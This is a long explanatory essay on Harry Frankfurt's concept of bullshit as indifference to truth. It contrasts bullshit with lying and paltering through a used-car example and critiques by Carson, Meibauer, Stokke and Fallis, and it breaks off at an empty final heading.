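# Bullshit as indifference to truth, and how it differs from lying and misleading

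## What separates lying, misleading and bullshitting?

Philosophers use the word "bullshit" for speech or text produced without concern for whether it is true. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed this sense in his essay *On Bullshit* and used it to distinguish bullshit from lying. The essay appeared in the journal *Raritan* in 1986 and as a short book in 2005. Philosophers have argued over the definition ever since, and psychologists have built experiments on it.

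Ordinary speakers use "bullshit" more loosely, for any nonsense or anything they resent. Frankfurt conceded that people often use it as "a generic term of abuse". An unfair parking ticket is bullshit in that sense, but his theory doesn't apply to it. The philosophical sense is narrower and concerns only a speaker's attitude to the truth of what she says.

A buyer asks four used-car sellers whether a certain car has been in an accident. Three of them have seen the repair bill, so they know it has. The honest seller says yes, the liar says no, and the misleader replies, truthfully, that the car passed inspection last month. The bullshitter has never looked into the car's history and says no because that sells cars.

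The liar, the misleader and the bullshitter may all leave the buyer with the same belief and the same bad car, but they have done different things. We need a few definitions to explain how.

### Assertion and the traditional definition of lying

To assert something is to present it as true and invite the hearer to rely on it. The philosopher Charles Fried compared an assertion to a warranty, in which the speaker implicitly promises that the statement is true and asks the hearer to believe it because of that promise more than any evidence. This fits a used-car sale well, since the buyer cannot see an old accident under new paint and has little to rely on besides the seller's word. A seller who rolls her eyes and says "Oh sure, it's been through three wars" has made a statement but not asserted it, because she is not asking anyone to rely on it.

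The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of lying, which has four conditions. A person lies when she makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it is true.

Lying requires a statement, so a seller who paints over a dent has not lied. Silence is not a lie either, unless the parties have agreed beforehand that it will count as an answer. The statement must also be addressed to the person lied to, so a seller who loudly tells a colleague that the car is spotless, hoping the buyer will overhear, has not lied to the buyer.

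The condition about belief matters most for understanding bullshit. It concerns what the speaker thinks, regardless of the facts. An honest seller who trusts a faulty record and passes on the error has not lied. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes the comrade is with his cousins, and he wants to send the guards the wrong way. By chance the comrade is in the cemetery, where the guards arrest him. On the traditional definition, Ibbieta lied, although what he said was true.

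A lie is still a lie if the hearer sees through it, but a person deceives someone only if she gets him to believe something false or keeps him believing it.

### Lying without the intention to deceive

Some philosophers now reject the last of the four conditions, the intention to be believed. Their main reason is the bald-faced lie, which the speaker tells without hope of fooling anyone. Thomas Carson's example is a student who has cheated in an examination. The student knows that the dean knows he is guilty, but also that the dean never punishes a student who does not confess, so he says that he did not cheat. He does not intend to change the dean's mind, and may even enjoy the thought that the dean knows. Carson's other example is a witness who gives false testimony because he fears the defendant's friends, although the evidence is so strong that he expects nobody to believe him.

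The same thing could happen on the car lot. Suppose the buyer is holding the repair bill where the seller can see it, and the dealership gives discounts only for accidents its staff admit to. If the seller says "No accidents", it would be odd to deny that she lied.

The rival definition therefore drops the intention to deceive and says that to lie is to assert what one believes to be false. This definition depends on what counts as asserting, since if merely saying something were enough, jokes and lines in a play would count as lies. Carson and Jennifer Saul say that a liar must speak in a setting where her words carry a guarantee of truth. Andreas Stokke uses the idea of common ground, meaning what the parties to a conversation accept for its purposes, whether or not they privately believe it. On his account, the student is lying because he proposes that he and the dean treat his innocence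 as settled, while an ironic speaker isn't lying because she doesn't propose that anyone accept what she literally says.

Jörg Meibauer defends the traditional view by arguing that the student and the witness do intend to deceive. Jennifer Lackey defends it by loosening the link to deception, so that concealing information is enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises another problem for Carson. Carson holds that guaranteeing a statement makes sense only if the speaker is inviting others to believe it, and the student apparently isn't inviting anyone to. If so, the student guarantees nothing and, by Carson's definition, has not lied.

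The same difficulty arises for any account that treats assertion as an invitation to rely on what one says. One reply is that a speaker can publicly invite reliance even when there is no chance the listener will believe him. On this view, the student puts his denial on the record as something the dean has to act on. That seems right for a disciplinary hearing or a courtroom, where the record has consequences, but less convincing for casual talk.

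In *Lying and Deception* (2010), Don Fallis considers a fallback for the traditional view that lying requires an intention to deceive. Even if it doesn't, the traditional definition might still capture the lies that philosophers mainly care about. The liar on the car lot tells a lie of this kind. She says no to a buyer who does not know better, and she wants him to believe it, so she counts as a liar whether or not the definition requires an intention to deceive.

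### Misleading and paltering

The misleader also wants the buyer to believe that the car has never been in an accident, but she avoids saying so. To mislead, as the term is used here, is to cause or try to cause a false belief without asserting anything one believes to be false. It does not require words. In Kant's example, a man tries to catch a thief by packing a bag as though he were leaving on a journey.

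Paltering is misleading someone with statements that are literally true. In one example from the literature, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She replies that Valentino has been sick with mononucleosis for the past two weeks. Her reply is true but misleading, because she went on a date with Valentino the night before.

Palters work because hearers expect an answer to bear on the question. When the buyer asks about accidents and hears a true statement about an inspection, he assumes that it answers his question and wrongly infers that there were no accidents, though the seller never said so. If he asked again, "So it was never in an accident?", she would have to tell the truth, lie or evade the question again.

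Sissela Bok drew the boundary elsewhere. She defined a lie as any intentionally deceptive message that someone states, which makes the answer about the inspection a lie. But people without philosophical training seem to manage the narrower distinction quite well. In *Artful Paltering*, Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017) gave 100 online participants definitions of paltering, lying with a false statement, and failing to correct a mistaken belief. The participants then sorted nine examples and got an average of 7.9 right.

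The same researchers asked 550 people to imagine selling a used car online. The car had twice failed to start in the past year, and a buyer wrote to ask whether it had ever had problems. Every participant could answer honestly. One group could instead lie by saying the car had never had problems, while the other could palter by saying it drove smoothly and had started without trouble the week before at −5 degrees Fahrenheit.

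In the first group, 55% chose the lie, and in the second, 71% chose the palter. The lie was more profitable, since participants received a one-dollar bonus for making the sale and the researchers had set the chance of a sale at 80% for a lie, 60% for a palter and 30% for the truth.

The sale was imaginary and the stakes were tiny, so the figures are weak evidence of how often real dealers lie. They do suggest that people feel a difference between stating a falsehood and steering someone towards one. Other researchers have disputed the data in some papers by Francesca Gino, one of the co-authors. Three of her four co-authors on this paper report that she was not involved in collecting its data, and the fourth says he does not know, according to Many Co-Authors' page *Living #49*.

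### The seller who never checked

Participants in the car experiment knew about the car's faults before they chose an answer. The bullshitter on the lot knows nothing about the car's past, so the definitions apply to her differently.

| Seller | What she believes | What she says | What she wants the buyer to believe | Would her words change if the car had never been in an accident? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
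| Honest seller | It has been in an accident | "Yes" | That it has been in an accident | Yes, she would say "No" |
| Liar | It has been in an accident | "No" | That it has not | No, but "No" would then be honest |
| Misleader | It has been in an accident | "It passed inspection last month" | That it has not | Probably, since she could safely say "No" |
| Bullshitter | Nothing either way | "No" | That it has not, whether or not this is so | No, and she would still not know whether "No" was true |

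As the last column shows, the liar would also say no if the car were undamaged, because she wants a sale and doesn't prefer falsehood for its own sake. She and the bullshitter would both give the same answer in either case. The difference is that the liar has a view about the car and says the opposite, while the bullshitter has no view.

Suppose the buyer says he will order a report on the car's history. The liar has reason to worry, because she knows what the report will show. The bullshitter may worry about losing the sale, but she knows no more than the buyer does about what the report will show.

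She has asserted that the car was never in an accident, but she believes neither that this is true nor that it is false. So she does not meet the traditional definition of lying, which requires her to believe that her statement is false. She does not meet the rival definition either, which drops the intention to deceive but keeps the requirement about belief.

Some philosophers would still call her a liar, because they think a person can lie without believing that her statement is false. Roy Sorensen defines lying as asserting what one does not believe, which the bullshitter does. Seana Shiffrin likewise holds that people who have no view on a matter lie if they make unqualified assertions about it. Carson accepts that a missing belief is enough, but his definitions also require the statement to be false, though he is willing to drop that requirement. As they stand, his definitions would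 make the bullshitter a liar only if the car really had been in an accident.

These wider definitions have some appeal, since the buyer has been let down in much the same way. But they group speakers who have no view with speakers who believe the opposite of what they say, and they still miss some indifferent speakers. For example, a seller may vaguely believe that the car is fine when she would have said no whatever she believed. She is not lying on any of these definitions, because she believes what she says, even though her belief had no influence on her answer.

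The bullshitter also doesn't have to mislead the buyer about the car, because she may be right by luck. If the car has never been in an accident, her answer is true, and so is the buyer's belief.

If the buyer believes what the bullshitter says about the car and it is false, she has caused him to have a false belief. Whether she has deceived him depends on the definition of deceiving. The traditional definition requires the deceiver to know or believe that the belief she causes is false, which the bullshitter does not. Carson's wider definition requires only that she does not believe it to be true. In a standard example supporting this definition, Michael has no opinion about the condition of a bridge but persuades Gertrude that it is safe. The bridge is dangerous, and it seems natural to say that he deceived her. On Carson's definition, whether the bullshitter deceives the buyer depends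 on whether her claim about the car is true, which she never checked.

Even when the car is sound, the buyer wrongly assumes that her "No" comes from someone who knows, or who has at least tried to find out. She lets him think so, and Frankfurt built his account of bullshit around this kind of pretence.

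## What did Frankfurt say bullshit is?

Frankfurt offered "a rough account" of bullshit. He thought any list of necessary and sufficient conditions would be somewhat arbitrary, partly because bullshit takes so many forms. He reached his account by trying a series of comparisons and keeping part of each, so some of his examples serve only one step of the argument and may not fit the finished account.

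### Humbug and the Fourth of July

Frankfurt starts with humbug, which he treats as a politer word for much the same thing as bullshit. The philosopher Max Black (1983) had already defined humbug, in *The prevalence of humbug, and other essays*, as "deceptive misrepresentation, short of lying" of somebody's own thoughts, feelings or attitudes, especially by pretentious words or deeds.

Frankfurt takes this definition phrase by phrase. If humbug is deceptive, the speaker must intend to deceive, so whether a remark is humbug, like whether it is a lie, depends at least partly on her state of mind. He sets pretentiousness aside. People often bullshit to look impressive, but that is only a motive, and there are others, such as the car-lot seller's wish to make a sale.

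Frankfurt has more trouble with the phrase "short of lying", because it suggests a scale and he cannot at first see what the scale would measure. He suggests that someone who falsely claims to have twenty dollars in his pocket deceives his hearer about both the money and his own belief about it. Strictly speaking, only the claim about the money is a lie, because the speaker never states his belief but lets the hearer infer it. Humbug might then be short of lying because the speaker mainly wants to give a false impression of her own mind, and can do so without stating anything about it.

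Frankfurt's example of a Fourth of July orator seems to illustrate bullshit well. The orator talks bombastically about a great and blessed country whose Founding Fathers had divine guidance. Frankfurt says he is not lying, because he is not trying to make his audience believe anything about American history that he thinks is false. He doesn't really care what they believe about it, but he wants them to see him as a patriot with deep feelings about his country and proper humility before God.

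Frankfurt agrees with Black that bullshit is short of lying and that bullshitters misrepresent themselves in some way, but he thinks Black describes both features wrongly. Much later in the essay, he says instead that a bullshitter misrepresents his "enterprise", meaning what he is doing when he speaks. Suppose the orator really is a devout patriot. He gives no false impression of his feelings, so he doesn't seem to meet Black's definition. But he may still be choosing every phrase for the applause while appearing to tell people about their history. On Frankfurt's account, that would make him a bullshitter.

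Black told an audience at Dartmouth College that humbug was more dangerous than lying "because you cannot catch it out", according to Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Humbug* (1982). One of his remedies was to ask the speaker, "Do you really believe that?" The question might embarrass an insincere orator, but the devout one could honestly say yes.

### Careless goods and careful advertisements

Frankfurt compares bullshit to the shoddy goods of a workman who cuts corners. He contrasts this workman with the builders of earlier times praised in some lines by Longfellow, which the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein once said could serve as his motto. Those builders took care even over parts of a building that nobody would see.

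Despite the comparison, Frankfurt does not think bullshit is always slapdash. He finds some of the clearest examples in advertising, public relations and politics, where skilled people use market research, opinion polls and psychological tests to get every word and image exactly right, though he thinks they are still lax about something.

*It's all bullshit* (2025), Prospect's review of the book's anniversary edition, finds an apparent contradiction between all this skill and the carelessness that Frankfurt associates with bullshit. The reviewer resolves it by saying that bullshitters are careless about truth but can still take great care over what they produce. For example, an advertising agency might test forty slogans for a face cream without asking whether the cream works.

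### Wittgenstein and the run-over dog

Frankfurt explains this kind of carelessness with a story told by Fania Pascal, who taught Wittgenstein Russian in Cambridge in the 1930s. She was in a nursing home after an operation on her tonsils. When Wittgenstein called, she croaked that she felt just like a run-over dog. He was disgusted and told her that she didn't know what a run-over dog feels like.

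Frankfurt finds this hard to believe and wonders whether Wittgenstein was making a joke that misfired. But he takes the story at face value, to see what a serious person could have objected to.

Wittgenstein thought Pascal claimed too much. She spoke as though she knew the particular way a run-over dog feels, when she knew only that it must be unpleasant, and she had not considered whether the comparison was accurate. Her fault, Frankfurt writes, is that "she is not even trying", whereas someone who makes a careless mistake is at least trying to get things right. She was not lying either, because she did feel bad and knew enough about dogs to know that a run-over one feels bad too. Her remark would have been a lie if she had felt fine.

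Here Frankfurt states his central idea, that "indifference to how things really are" is essential to bullshit. Pascal's remark, like the car seller's unchecked "No", was based on neither a belief that it was true nor a belief that it was false.

A writer on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics argues that Pascal used an ordinary figure of speech, and that Wittgenstein was the one bullshitting, because he pretended to forget how figures of speech work. That seems fair to Pascal, since someone who says she is as sick as a dog isn't making a claim about dogs.

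Frankfurt half agrees, since he calls Wittgenstein's reaction "absurdly intolerant". His argument only requires that Wittgenstein took the remark seriously, as an informative description of how Pascal felt. The difference between true and false is crucial to describing something, so a person who offers a description without caring whether it is accurate is at fault. A novelist who makes up a character's illness isn't offering a description in this sense, and nobody would complain that she hadn't checked it.

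### Bull sessions and bluffs

Frankfurt next looks at related words in the *Oxford English Dictionary*, including "bull session", which the dictionary defines as an informal conversation, especially among men. He thinks this definition leaves out what is distinctive about a bull session. People talk about subjects such as religion, politics or sex and try out opinions to hear how they sound and how others react. Everyone understands that the speakers may not believe what they say, which lets them speak more freely.

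The talk in a bull session resembles bullshit because a concern for truth does not much constrain it. Frankfurt denies that it is bullshit, though, because the speakers do not pretend to be more concerned with truth than they are. A student who declares that marriage is a form of theft is not inviting his friends to rely on the claim, so he has not really asserted it.

British soldiers used "bull" differently, to mean the pointless drill and polishing that officers imposed on them. Frankfurt sees this activity, too, as disconnected from the purpose that is supposed to justify it. Bullshit does little to inform anyone, just as polishing boots does little to win a war, although people present both as serious contributions.

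Bluffing is closer to bullshit. The dictionary quotes lines by the poet Ezra Pound in which someone demands the names of the books of the Bible and adds "don't bullshit ME". The other person has apparently claimed to know the Bible, and the speaker wants proof. Frankfurt says that bluffing, like bullshit, is more a matter of fakery than falsity. For example, a counterfeit banknote might match a real one in every detail and still be fake because of how it was made.

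This is how bullshit can be true. Even if the car seller's "No" happened to be right, it was fake, because it passed for the answer of someone who knew. So to find out whether she was bullshitting, the buyer would have to learn how she came to say it, not just check the car.

### What a liar has to keep track of

In Eric Ambler's novel *Dirty Story*, a man remembers his father's advice: "Never tell a lie when you can bullshit your way through." Frankfurt asks why anyone would think this good advice. One possibility is that people tend to be more forgiving of bullshit than of lies, which often outrage them. He leaves it to the reader to work out why.

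Frankfurt suspects that the father was drawn to the freedom of bullshitting. A liar inserts one falsehood at a particular point among truths and has to make it fit. The liar on the car lot knows about the repair bill, so she must steer the buyer away from the mechanic and have a story ready about the new paint. The bullshitter has no particular falsehood to protect, so she can add a careful retired owner and a heated garage if that seems to please the buyer. Frankfurt thinks lying is closer to a craft and bullshitting closer to an art, which is why people speak of a "bullshit artist". He adds that bullshitting is not necessarily easier than lying.

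In Frankfurt's view, a liar has to think he knows the truth, because he is trying to lead people away from it. By taking the truth into account, he shows it a kind of respect. A bullshitter does not need to have any view of the facts.

Frankfurt allows that a bullshitter may pay attention to the facts when they affect his chances of "getting away with what he says". A politician might ask his staff to check a figure because he expects a journalist to check it too. Frankfurt's wording varies, however. In one place he says that the truth of a bullshitter's statements is "of no central interest" to the bullshitter, and in another that the bullshitter pays no attention to the truth at all. The weaker version seems more accurate, since few speakers could get away with ignoring the facts completely.

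But most liars, like the one on the car lot, have no particular interest in falsehood either. Frankfurt addresses this using Saint Augustine's division of lies into eight types by purpose. In seven of them, the speaker lies to get something else, and we can call him an ordinary liar. In the remaining type, which Augustine called the real lie, he lies purely for the pleasure of deceiving. Real liars are rare, and Augustine ranked their kind of lie as less serious than three of the other types.

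Frankfurt compares how each speaker treats the fact that a statement is false. The real liar treats it as a reason to make the statement. Most people treat it as a reason not to, though often a weak one, and the ordinary liar overrides it. The bullshitter doesn't treat it as a reason either way. In the car lot example, this is a fine distinction that depends on whether the seller's belief about the car played any part in her decision about what to say.

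This leads to Frankfurt's best-known claim, that bullshit is a greater enemy of the truth than lies are. An honest person responds to the facts as they understand them by reporting them, and a liar by hiding them, but a bullshitter does neither. Frankfurt also thinks that someone who constantly says whatever suits her may lose the habit of paying attention to how things are, and that lying has this effect to a lesser degree.

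Black worried that hearers could not detect humbug, whereas Frankfurt was more concerned about what bullshitting does to the speaker. Even if Frankfurt is right, that does not settle whether bullshitting someone wrongs her more than lying to her.

### Two conditions

Frankfurt's essay contains two tests for bullshit. The indifference condition is that the speaker doesn't care whether what she says is true. The concealment condition is that she misrepresents what she is up to, by hiding that she isn't trying to report the facts. After the story about Pascal, Frankfurt says that indifference is essential to bullshit. Later, he says the bullshitter's "only indispensably distinctive characteristic" is that he misrepresents what he is up to.

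The two statements can be reconciled. A liar and a bullshitter both hide that they are not trying to report the facts, but Frankfurt distinguishes them by what else they hide. The liar hides that she wants the buyer to believe something she thinks is false, while the bullshitter hides that she doesn't much care whether her words are true. Nobody can hide an indifference she does not have, so anyone who meets the second test in this sense also meets the first.

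Maes and Schaubroeck, in *Different Kinds and Aspects of Bullshit*, likewise take Frankfurt to require both indifference and pretence. Frankfurt seems to have kept both in *On Truth*, the sequel to *On Bullshit*. According to Mail & Guardian's *Philosopher seeks truth in sequel to On Bullshit* (2006), he described bullshitters in the sequel as "fakers and phonies" who try to manipulate people's opinions and do not care whether what they say is true.

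His own examples do not all pass both tests.

| Example | Is the speaker indifferent to truth? | Does the speaker hide it? | Does Frankfurt call it bullshit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth of July orator | Apparently | Yes | Yes, or at least humbug |
| Someone bluffing about the Bible | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pascal's remark about the dog | Yes, as Wittgenstein heard it | Apparently not | He says only that Wittgenstein thought so |
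| Advertising | Often | Sometimes | Yes, he treats it as a classic case |
| Bull session | To some degree | No | No |

Frankfurt says the orator does not care what his audience believes about history. This is slightly different from not caring whether his own statements are true, since he might have studied the founders for years and believe every word he says. Presumably Frankfurt means that the orator would give the same speech whatever historians found. The orator also has something to hide, because the crowd would probably think less of him if it knew he was performing for its approval.

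Pascal's remark is harder to fit into Frankfurt's account because, as Maes and Schaubroeck point out, she was not hiding anything or deceiving anyone. Frankfurt could reply that he never called her remark bullshit himself and was only explaining why Wittgenstein would. Maes and Schaubroeck answer that Wittgenstein objected to her lack of concern for accuracy and did not accuse her of being phony. So if he thought her remark was bullshit, her indifference alone must have been enough to make it bullshit.

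The best defence of Frankfurt is probably that he had not finished defining bullshit when he discussed Pascal. He introduces her lack of concern for truth with the words "roughly speaking, for now", and brings in pretence only afterwards, with the bull session. This reading makes the essay consistent, but it also means that the Pascal example, the most detailed in the essay, lacks the pretence he later calls indispensable.

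Frankfurt's account also has a problem with people who bullshit without meaning to. In a footnote, he observes that if insincerity were essential to bull, nobody could produce it inadvertently. The same follows from the concealment condition, since he says the bullshitter necessarily attempts to deceive people about his enterprise, and nobody attempts something by accident. Yet he describes Pascal as speaking thoughtlessly.

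Frankfurt does not say what advertisers hide. Most people know that an advertisement exists to sell something. Prospect's examples of bullshit include L'Oréal's slogan "Because you're worth it", and it is hard to see what that conceals. A claim that a cream removes wrinkles in two weeks is different, because the company words it as a finding and wants customers to take it as one. Some advertising therefore seems to meet both conditions and some only the first.

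Frankfurt could keep the slogans by dropping the concealment condition, but then he would lose his reason for excluding bull sessions. Maes and Schaubroeck are willing to accept this loss, since people in a bull session would themselves say they were talking bullshit.

### Why there is so much of it

Frankfurt opens by remarking on how much bullshit there is, but he does not claim that it is becoming more common. He says that people communicate more than ever before, and that the proportion of bullshit may not have increased. Prospect wrongly credits him with saying that bullshit was growing exponentially.

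Frankfurt's simplest explanation for bullshit is that people often have to talk about things they do not fully understand, especially in public life. Many also believe that citizens of a democracy should have an opinion about everything, or at least about how the country is run. He thinks the problem is even worse for someone who feels a moral duty to judge events in all parts of the world.

Frankfurt calls bullshit "unavoidable" when people have to talk about things they don't know about, which is too strong. A minister who is asked about a crop disease she has never heard of can say that she will find out. If she bluffs, it is probably because she has something to lose by admitting ignorance. People can also be ignorant and still care about the truth. A citizen with badly informed opinions about foreign policy may care very much whether they are true. She is then wrong or overconfident,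 but she is not a bullshitter by Frankfurt's own test.

He also sees a deeper cause in what he calls "antirealist" doctrines, which deny that people can reliably know how things are. According to Frankfurt, someone who no longer believes she can tell true statements from false ones has two options. She can stop making claims about the facts, which means giving up both lying and telling the truth. Or she can keep making claims that purport to describe how things are, but these can only be bullshit.

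Naessan, in *On Bullshit by Harry Frankfurt*, reads these pages partly as an attack on postmodernism, though he notes that Frankfurt never uses the word. A remark reported in Prospect supports this reading. In an interview after the book came out, Frankfurt said it was appropriate that he had written the essay at Yale, then a centre of postmodern literary theory, because Yale could be called "the bull-capital of the world".

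This second explanation is more speculative than the first. Frankfurt names nobody who holds these doctrines and gives no evidence that they have influenced how most people talk. People can also bullshit without a theory of truth, as the car seller can by saying no without checking.

### Sincerity

Frankfurt thinks that some people who lose confidence in objective truth adopt sincerity as their ideal instead. Because they believe they cannot be true to the facts, they try mainly to give an honest picture of themselves rather than a correct description of the world. Prospect notes that the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch had made a similar complaint in 1961, when she wrote that "for the hard idea of truth we have substituted a facile idea of sincerity".

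Frankfurt thinks this makes no sense. These people deny that anything has a definite nature that one could describe correctly, but make an exception for themselves. He argues that this exception is a poor one, because conscious beings exist only in response to other things, so people cannot know themselves without knowing something about the world. He also sees no reason to think that truths about oneself are the easiest to discover. Human natures are, if anything, less stable than the natures of other things. He concludes that "insofar as this is the case, sincerity itself is bullshit".

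The "insofar" limits Frankfurt's criticism to people who offer sincerity as a substitute for getting things right. He is not saying that anyone who honestly reports a headache is bullshitting. But someone may announce who she really is as though she were reporting a fact. If she has no settled nature, or has never tried to find out what it is, little constrains what she says.

Even so, the conclusion doesn't follow easily from his own definition. Someone who cares about describing herself accurately and hides nothing about what she is doing meets neither of its conditions. His argument does show that sincere people still have to attend to the facts. Pascal was presumably sincere when she said she felt like a run-over dog, but that description depended on how such a dog feels, which she did not know.

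## Must a bullshitter be indifferent to truth, or hide what they are doing?

Frankfurt's critics have tested his two conditions with examples of speakers who seem plainly to be bullshitting but who care whether their words are true, or who hide nothing. Philosophers sometimes disagree about these examples, and Briciu (2021), in *Bullshit, trust, and evidence*, warns that some of the disputes may have no solution because people's intuitions differ about which remarks are bullshit. So an example counts against a definition only for someone who agrees that it is bullshit, and defenders of Frankfurt have sometimes replied that it is not.

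### Speakers who take care to say only true things

The best-known examples against the indifference condition come from Thomas Carson, who gave them in a 2010 book and in a 2016 paper on Frankfurt and his critic G. A. Cohen. In one, a student cannot answer an exam question but hopes for partial credit. False statements would lose her marks, so she pads her answer with things she is sure of. If the question were why the French Revolution broke out in 1789, she might write that it was a turning point in European history, that historians still argue about it and that it paved the way for Napoleon. She has taken care to write only true statements, but she has not said why the Revolution broke out.

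*What's Wrong with Bullshit* (Cova, 2024) retells another of Carson's cases. A politician opposes abortion but does not want to lose voters who support a right to it. When asked whether she would nominate Supreme Court judges who support Roe v. Wade, the ruling that once protected that right, she says that there are many things to take into account, that the Court is a venerable institution and that she would look for an outstanding legal mind. She does not want to be caught saying something false on television, so she takes care that each sentence is true.

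If the student and the politician are bullshitting, people can bullshit without being indifferent to the truth of what they say. Jörg Meibauer replies that neither of them is bullshitting. In *Aspects of a theory of bullshit*, Meibauer (2016) defines bullshit as insincere assertion by someone who has only a loose concern for the truth, does not want the hearer to notice this, and expresses more certainty than they should. The student who pads her answer is strictly concerned with the truth, and she is entitled to be certain that the Revolution came before Napoleon. This reply is consistent, but it uses the disputed definition to decide the cases that should test it. Most people who have marked exams would probably say the student was bullshitting.

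A defender could say instead that the student does not really care about truth, only about marks, and would write falsehoods if they earned more. Frankfurt allowed that a bullshitter may pay attention to the facts in order to get away with what he says, and the student may be doing the same. Cova thinks this reply would count too many people as bullshitters. He imagines a scientist who wants a Nobel Prize more than he wants the truth, but who checks his evidence carefully because he knows his theories must be true to win it. If caring about truth only as a means counts as indifference, this scientist is bullshitting whenever he presents his results, and so are almost all liars, since few people lie for the sake of lying.

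Another reply concerns what a speaker communicates beyond her literal words. In an example from Briciu, Ann asks Bea whether Smith has a girlfriend. Bea has no idea but wants to seem well informed, so she answers that he has been visiting New York a lot lately. She knows that this is true but doesn't care whether what she is hinting at is true. By padding her answer, the student also hints that she understands the topic. She is not indifferent to whether this is true, though, because she knows it is false and hopes the examiner won't notice. This makes her more like a palterer than like Bea.

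### Lies that are also bullshit

Frankfurt later said that someone can lie and bullshit at once, though his essay contrasts the two so sharply that a reader could easily think otherwise. A person can do both because it is possible to know a fact without caring about it. *Bullshitters and Ordinary Liars* (Stokke and Fallis, 2025) quotes his 2002 reply to Cohen, in which he considered advertisers who decide what to say without caring what the truth is. If they also happen to know something damaging about the product, he wrote, "they end up not merely bullshitting but telling lies as well".

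Stokke and Fallis illustrate this with a version of Frankfurt's Fourth of July orator who tells the crowd that George Washington chopped down a cherry tree. She has researched Washington's life and firmly believes he never did. She is lying, because she asserts something she believes to be false. She is also bullshitting, because she doesn't care whether anyone believes the story as long as the crowd thinks she is a patriot.

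Most liars care whether people believe them, and whether they are also bullshitting depends on what they want. Augustine distinguishes the real liar from all other liars. An ordinary liar wants someone to believe a particular thing, which happens to be false. In an example from Stokke and Fallis, Ben invites Jerry to dinner, and Jerry, who would rather stay home and watch television, says he is having dinner with his mother. Jerry needs Ben to believe this claim, but has no desire for it to be false.

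A real liar aims to say something false. For example, children might tell a stranger that the library is two blocks away for the fun of sending him the wrong way. Any direction would serve the joke as long as it was wrong. A real liar therefore has to care whether his statement is false, so he cannot also be bullshitting. Stokke and Fallis add that a real liar need not lie for pleasure. Someone might want an adversary to believe a false story in order to discredit the adversary later. They would probably count this person as a real liar too, because he needs the story to be false.

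Don Fallis once held that all ordinary liars are bullshitters. He and Stokke describe this as the conclusion of his 2015 paper, *Frankfurt Wasn't Bullshitting!* The argument is that an ordinary liar is trying neither to be truthful nor to say something false. She is after something else, such as money or an evening at home. On this view, Frankfurt was right that bullshitters are indifferent to truth, but he had identified an aspect of everyday lying rather than something separate from it. There would still be pure bullshit, which involves no lie.

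The defence greatly narrows Frankfurt's contrast between liars and bullshitters. He thought that liars show the truth a kind of respect that bullshitters do not. If ordinary liars are as indifferent to the truth as bullshitters, only real liars show that respect. In claiming that bullshit is a greater enemy of the truth than lies are, Frankfurt would then be comparing bullshit with a kind of lying that hardly ever happens.

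### Indifference to the question

By 2017 Fallis had changed his mind. He and Andreas Stokke argued that bullshitters are indifferent to inquiry, the shared attempt by people in a conversation to find out how things are, though they may care whether each sentence is true.

People pursue an inquiry by taking up smaller questions, such as when the bus leaves or whether John has done his homework. Stokke and Fallis, drawing on Craige Roberts, call these "questions under discussion". Nobody has to ask them aloud. For example, someone who remarks that it always rains in Chicago raises a question about the weather there and answers it at the same time.

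Their definition, which Cova quotes, has two parts. A speaker is bullshitting relative to a question under discussion, q, if and only if

1. she contributes a claim, p, as an answer to q, and
2. she is not concerned that p be an answer her evidence suggests is true, and not concerned that p be an answer her evidence suggests is false.

An honest speaker wants to give an answer that her evidence supports, a liar wants to give one that her evidence contradicts, and a bullshitter has neither aim. Because the definition is relative to a question, the same sentence can be bullshit in reply to one question and honest in reply to another.

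The padding student offers her sentence about Napoleon as an answer to the question of why the Revolution broke out. She cares that the sentence is true but not whether it is a true answer to that question, so she is bullshitting. If the examiner had asked what the Revolution led to, she could have written the same sentence honestly. Likewise, the politician's remarks about the Court are true, but she does not care whether they answer the question about Roe v. Wade.

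The orator also fits the definition. He would say whatever made him look patriotic, and he is not trying to settle any question about the founding of the United States, with either a true or a false answer. He fits the definition even if he knows that the cherry-tree story is false, because he still has no interest in getting his audience to accept a false answer about Washington.

On the car lot, the buyer asks the question himself. The seller who never checked replies "No" without any evidence and does not care what the evidence would show, so she is bullshitting. The liar, who has seen the repair bill, is harder to classify. She has no particular wish to give a false answer and would be delighted if the car were sound. But she believes the answer "No" is false and wants the buyer to accept it. Stokke and Fallis explain that on their 2017 view this is enough to distinguish her from a bullshitter.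 She is steering the buyer's inquiry towards a definite conclusion, whereas the orator does not care where any inquiry ends up.

But the seller who never checked is steering the buyer towards the same conclusion, for the same reason. The two sellers differ only in that one of them believes the answer is false. If that belief doesn't affect what she decides to say, it is hard to see why it should count as a concern with the truth.

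### Would she have said it anyway?

Stokke and Fallis (2025) discuss this difficulty using a case much like the liar on the car lot. Louise wants to sell Tom an umbrella and knows he is going to Chicago. She tells him it is always raining there at that time of year, although she believes the opposite. Some people feel that Louise is both lying and bullshitting, but that Jerry, who makes up a dinner with his mother, is only lying.

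To explain the difference, they explore a new test. A speaker is not guided by the truth if she would say the same thing for the same reasons whether she believed it was true or false. Louise would talk about the rain to sell the umbrella either way. Jerry invents a dinner to spare Ben's feelings, but if he really had been having dinner with his mother, he would have said so because it was true.

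On this test, the liar on the car lot is also a bullshitter if she would deny an accident purely to make a sale even when the car had never been in one. The seller who vaguely believes that the car is fine, but would have said so whatever she believed, is a bullshitter too, though none of the definitions of lying covers her.

The result depends heavily on how we describe people's reasons. If Jerry mainly wants to avoid going to Ben's house, he would mention a real dinner for the same reason he invented one, and Stokke and Fallis concede that he would then arguably be bullshitting. They also consider the objection that if Louise believed her claim about the rain, she might make it because it was true. They reply that one could still rebuke her for saying it just to sell the umbrella, whereas it would be odd to rebuke Jerry for mentioning a dinner he really was going to. They may be right,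 but anyone who thinks Louise and Jerry are alike will probably find the two rebukes equally fair.

The new test also fails to count Carson's cases as bullshit. The padding student would have left out any sentence she believed to be false, so the truth does guide what she writes. Because the test depends only on whether the speaker believes her own statement, it brings back the problem that the inquiry account solved.

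### Fancy menus and automatic answers

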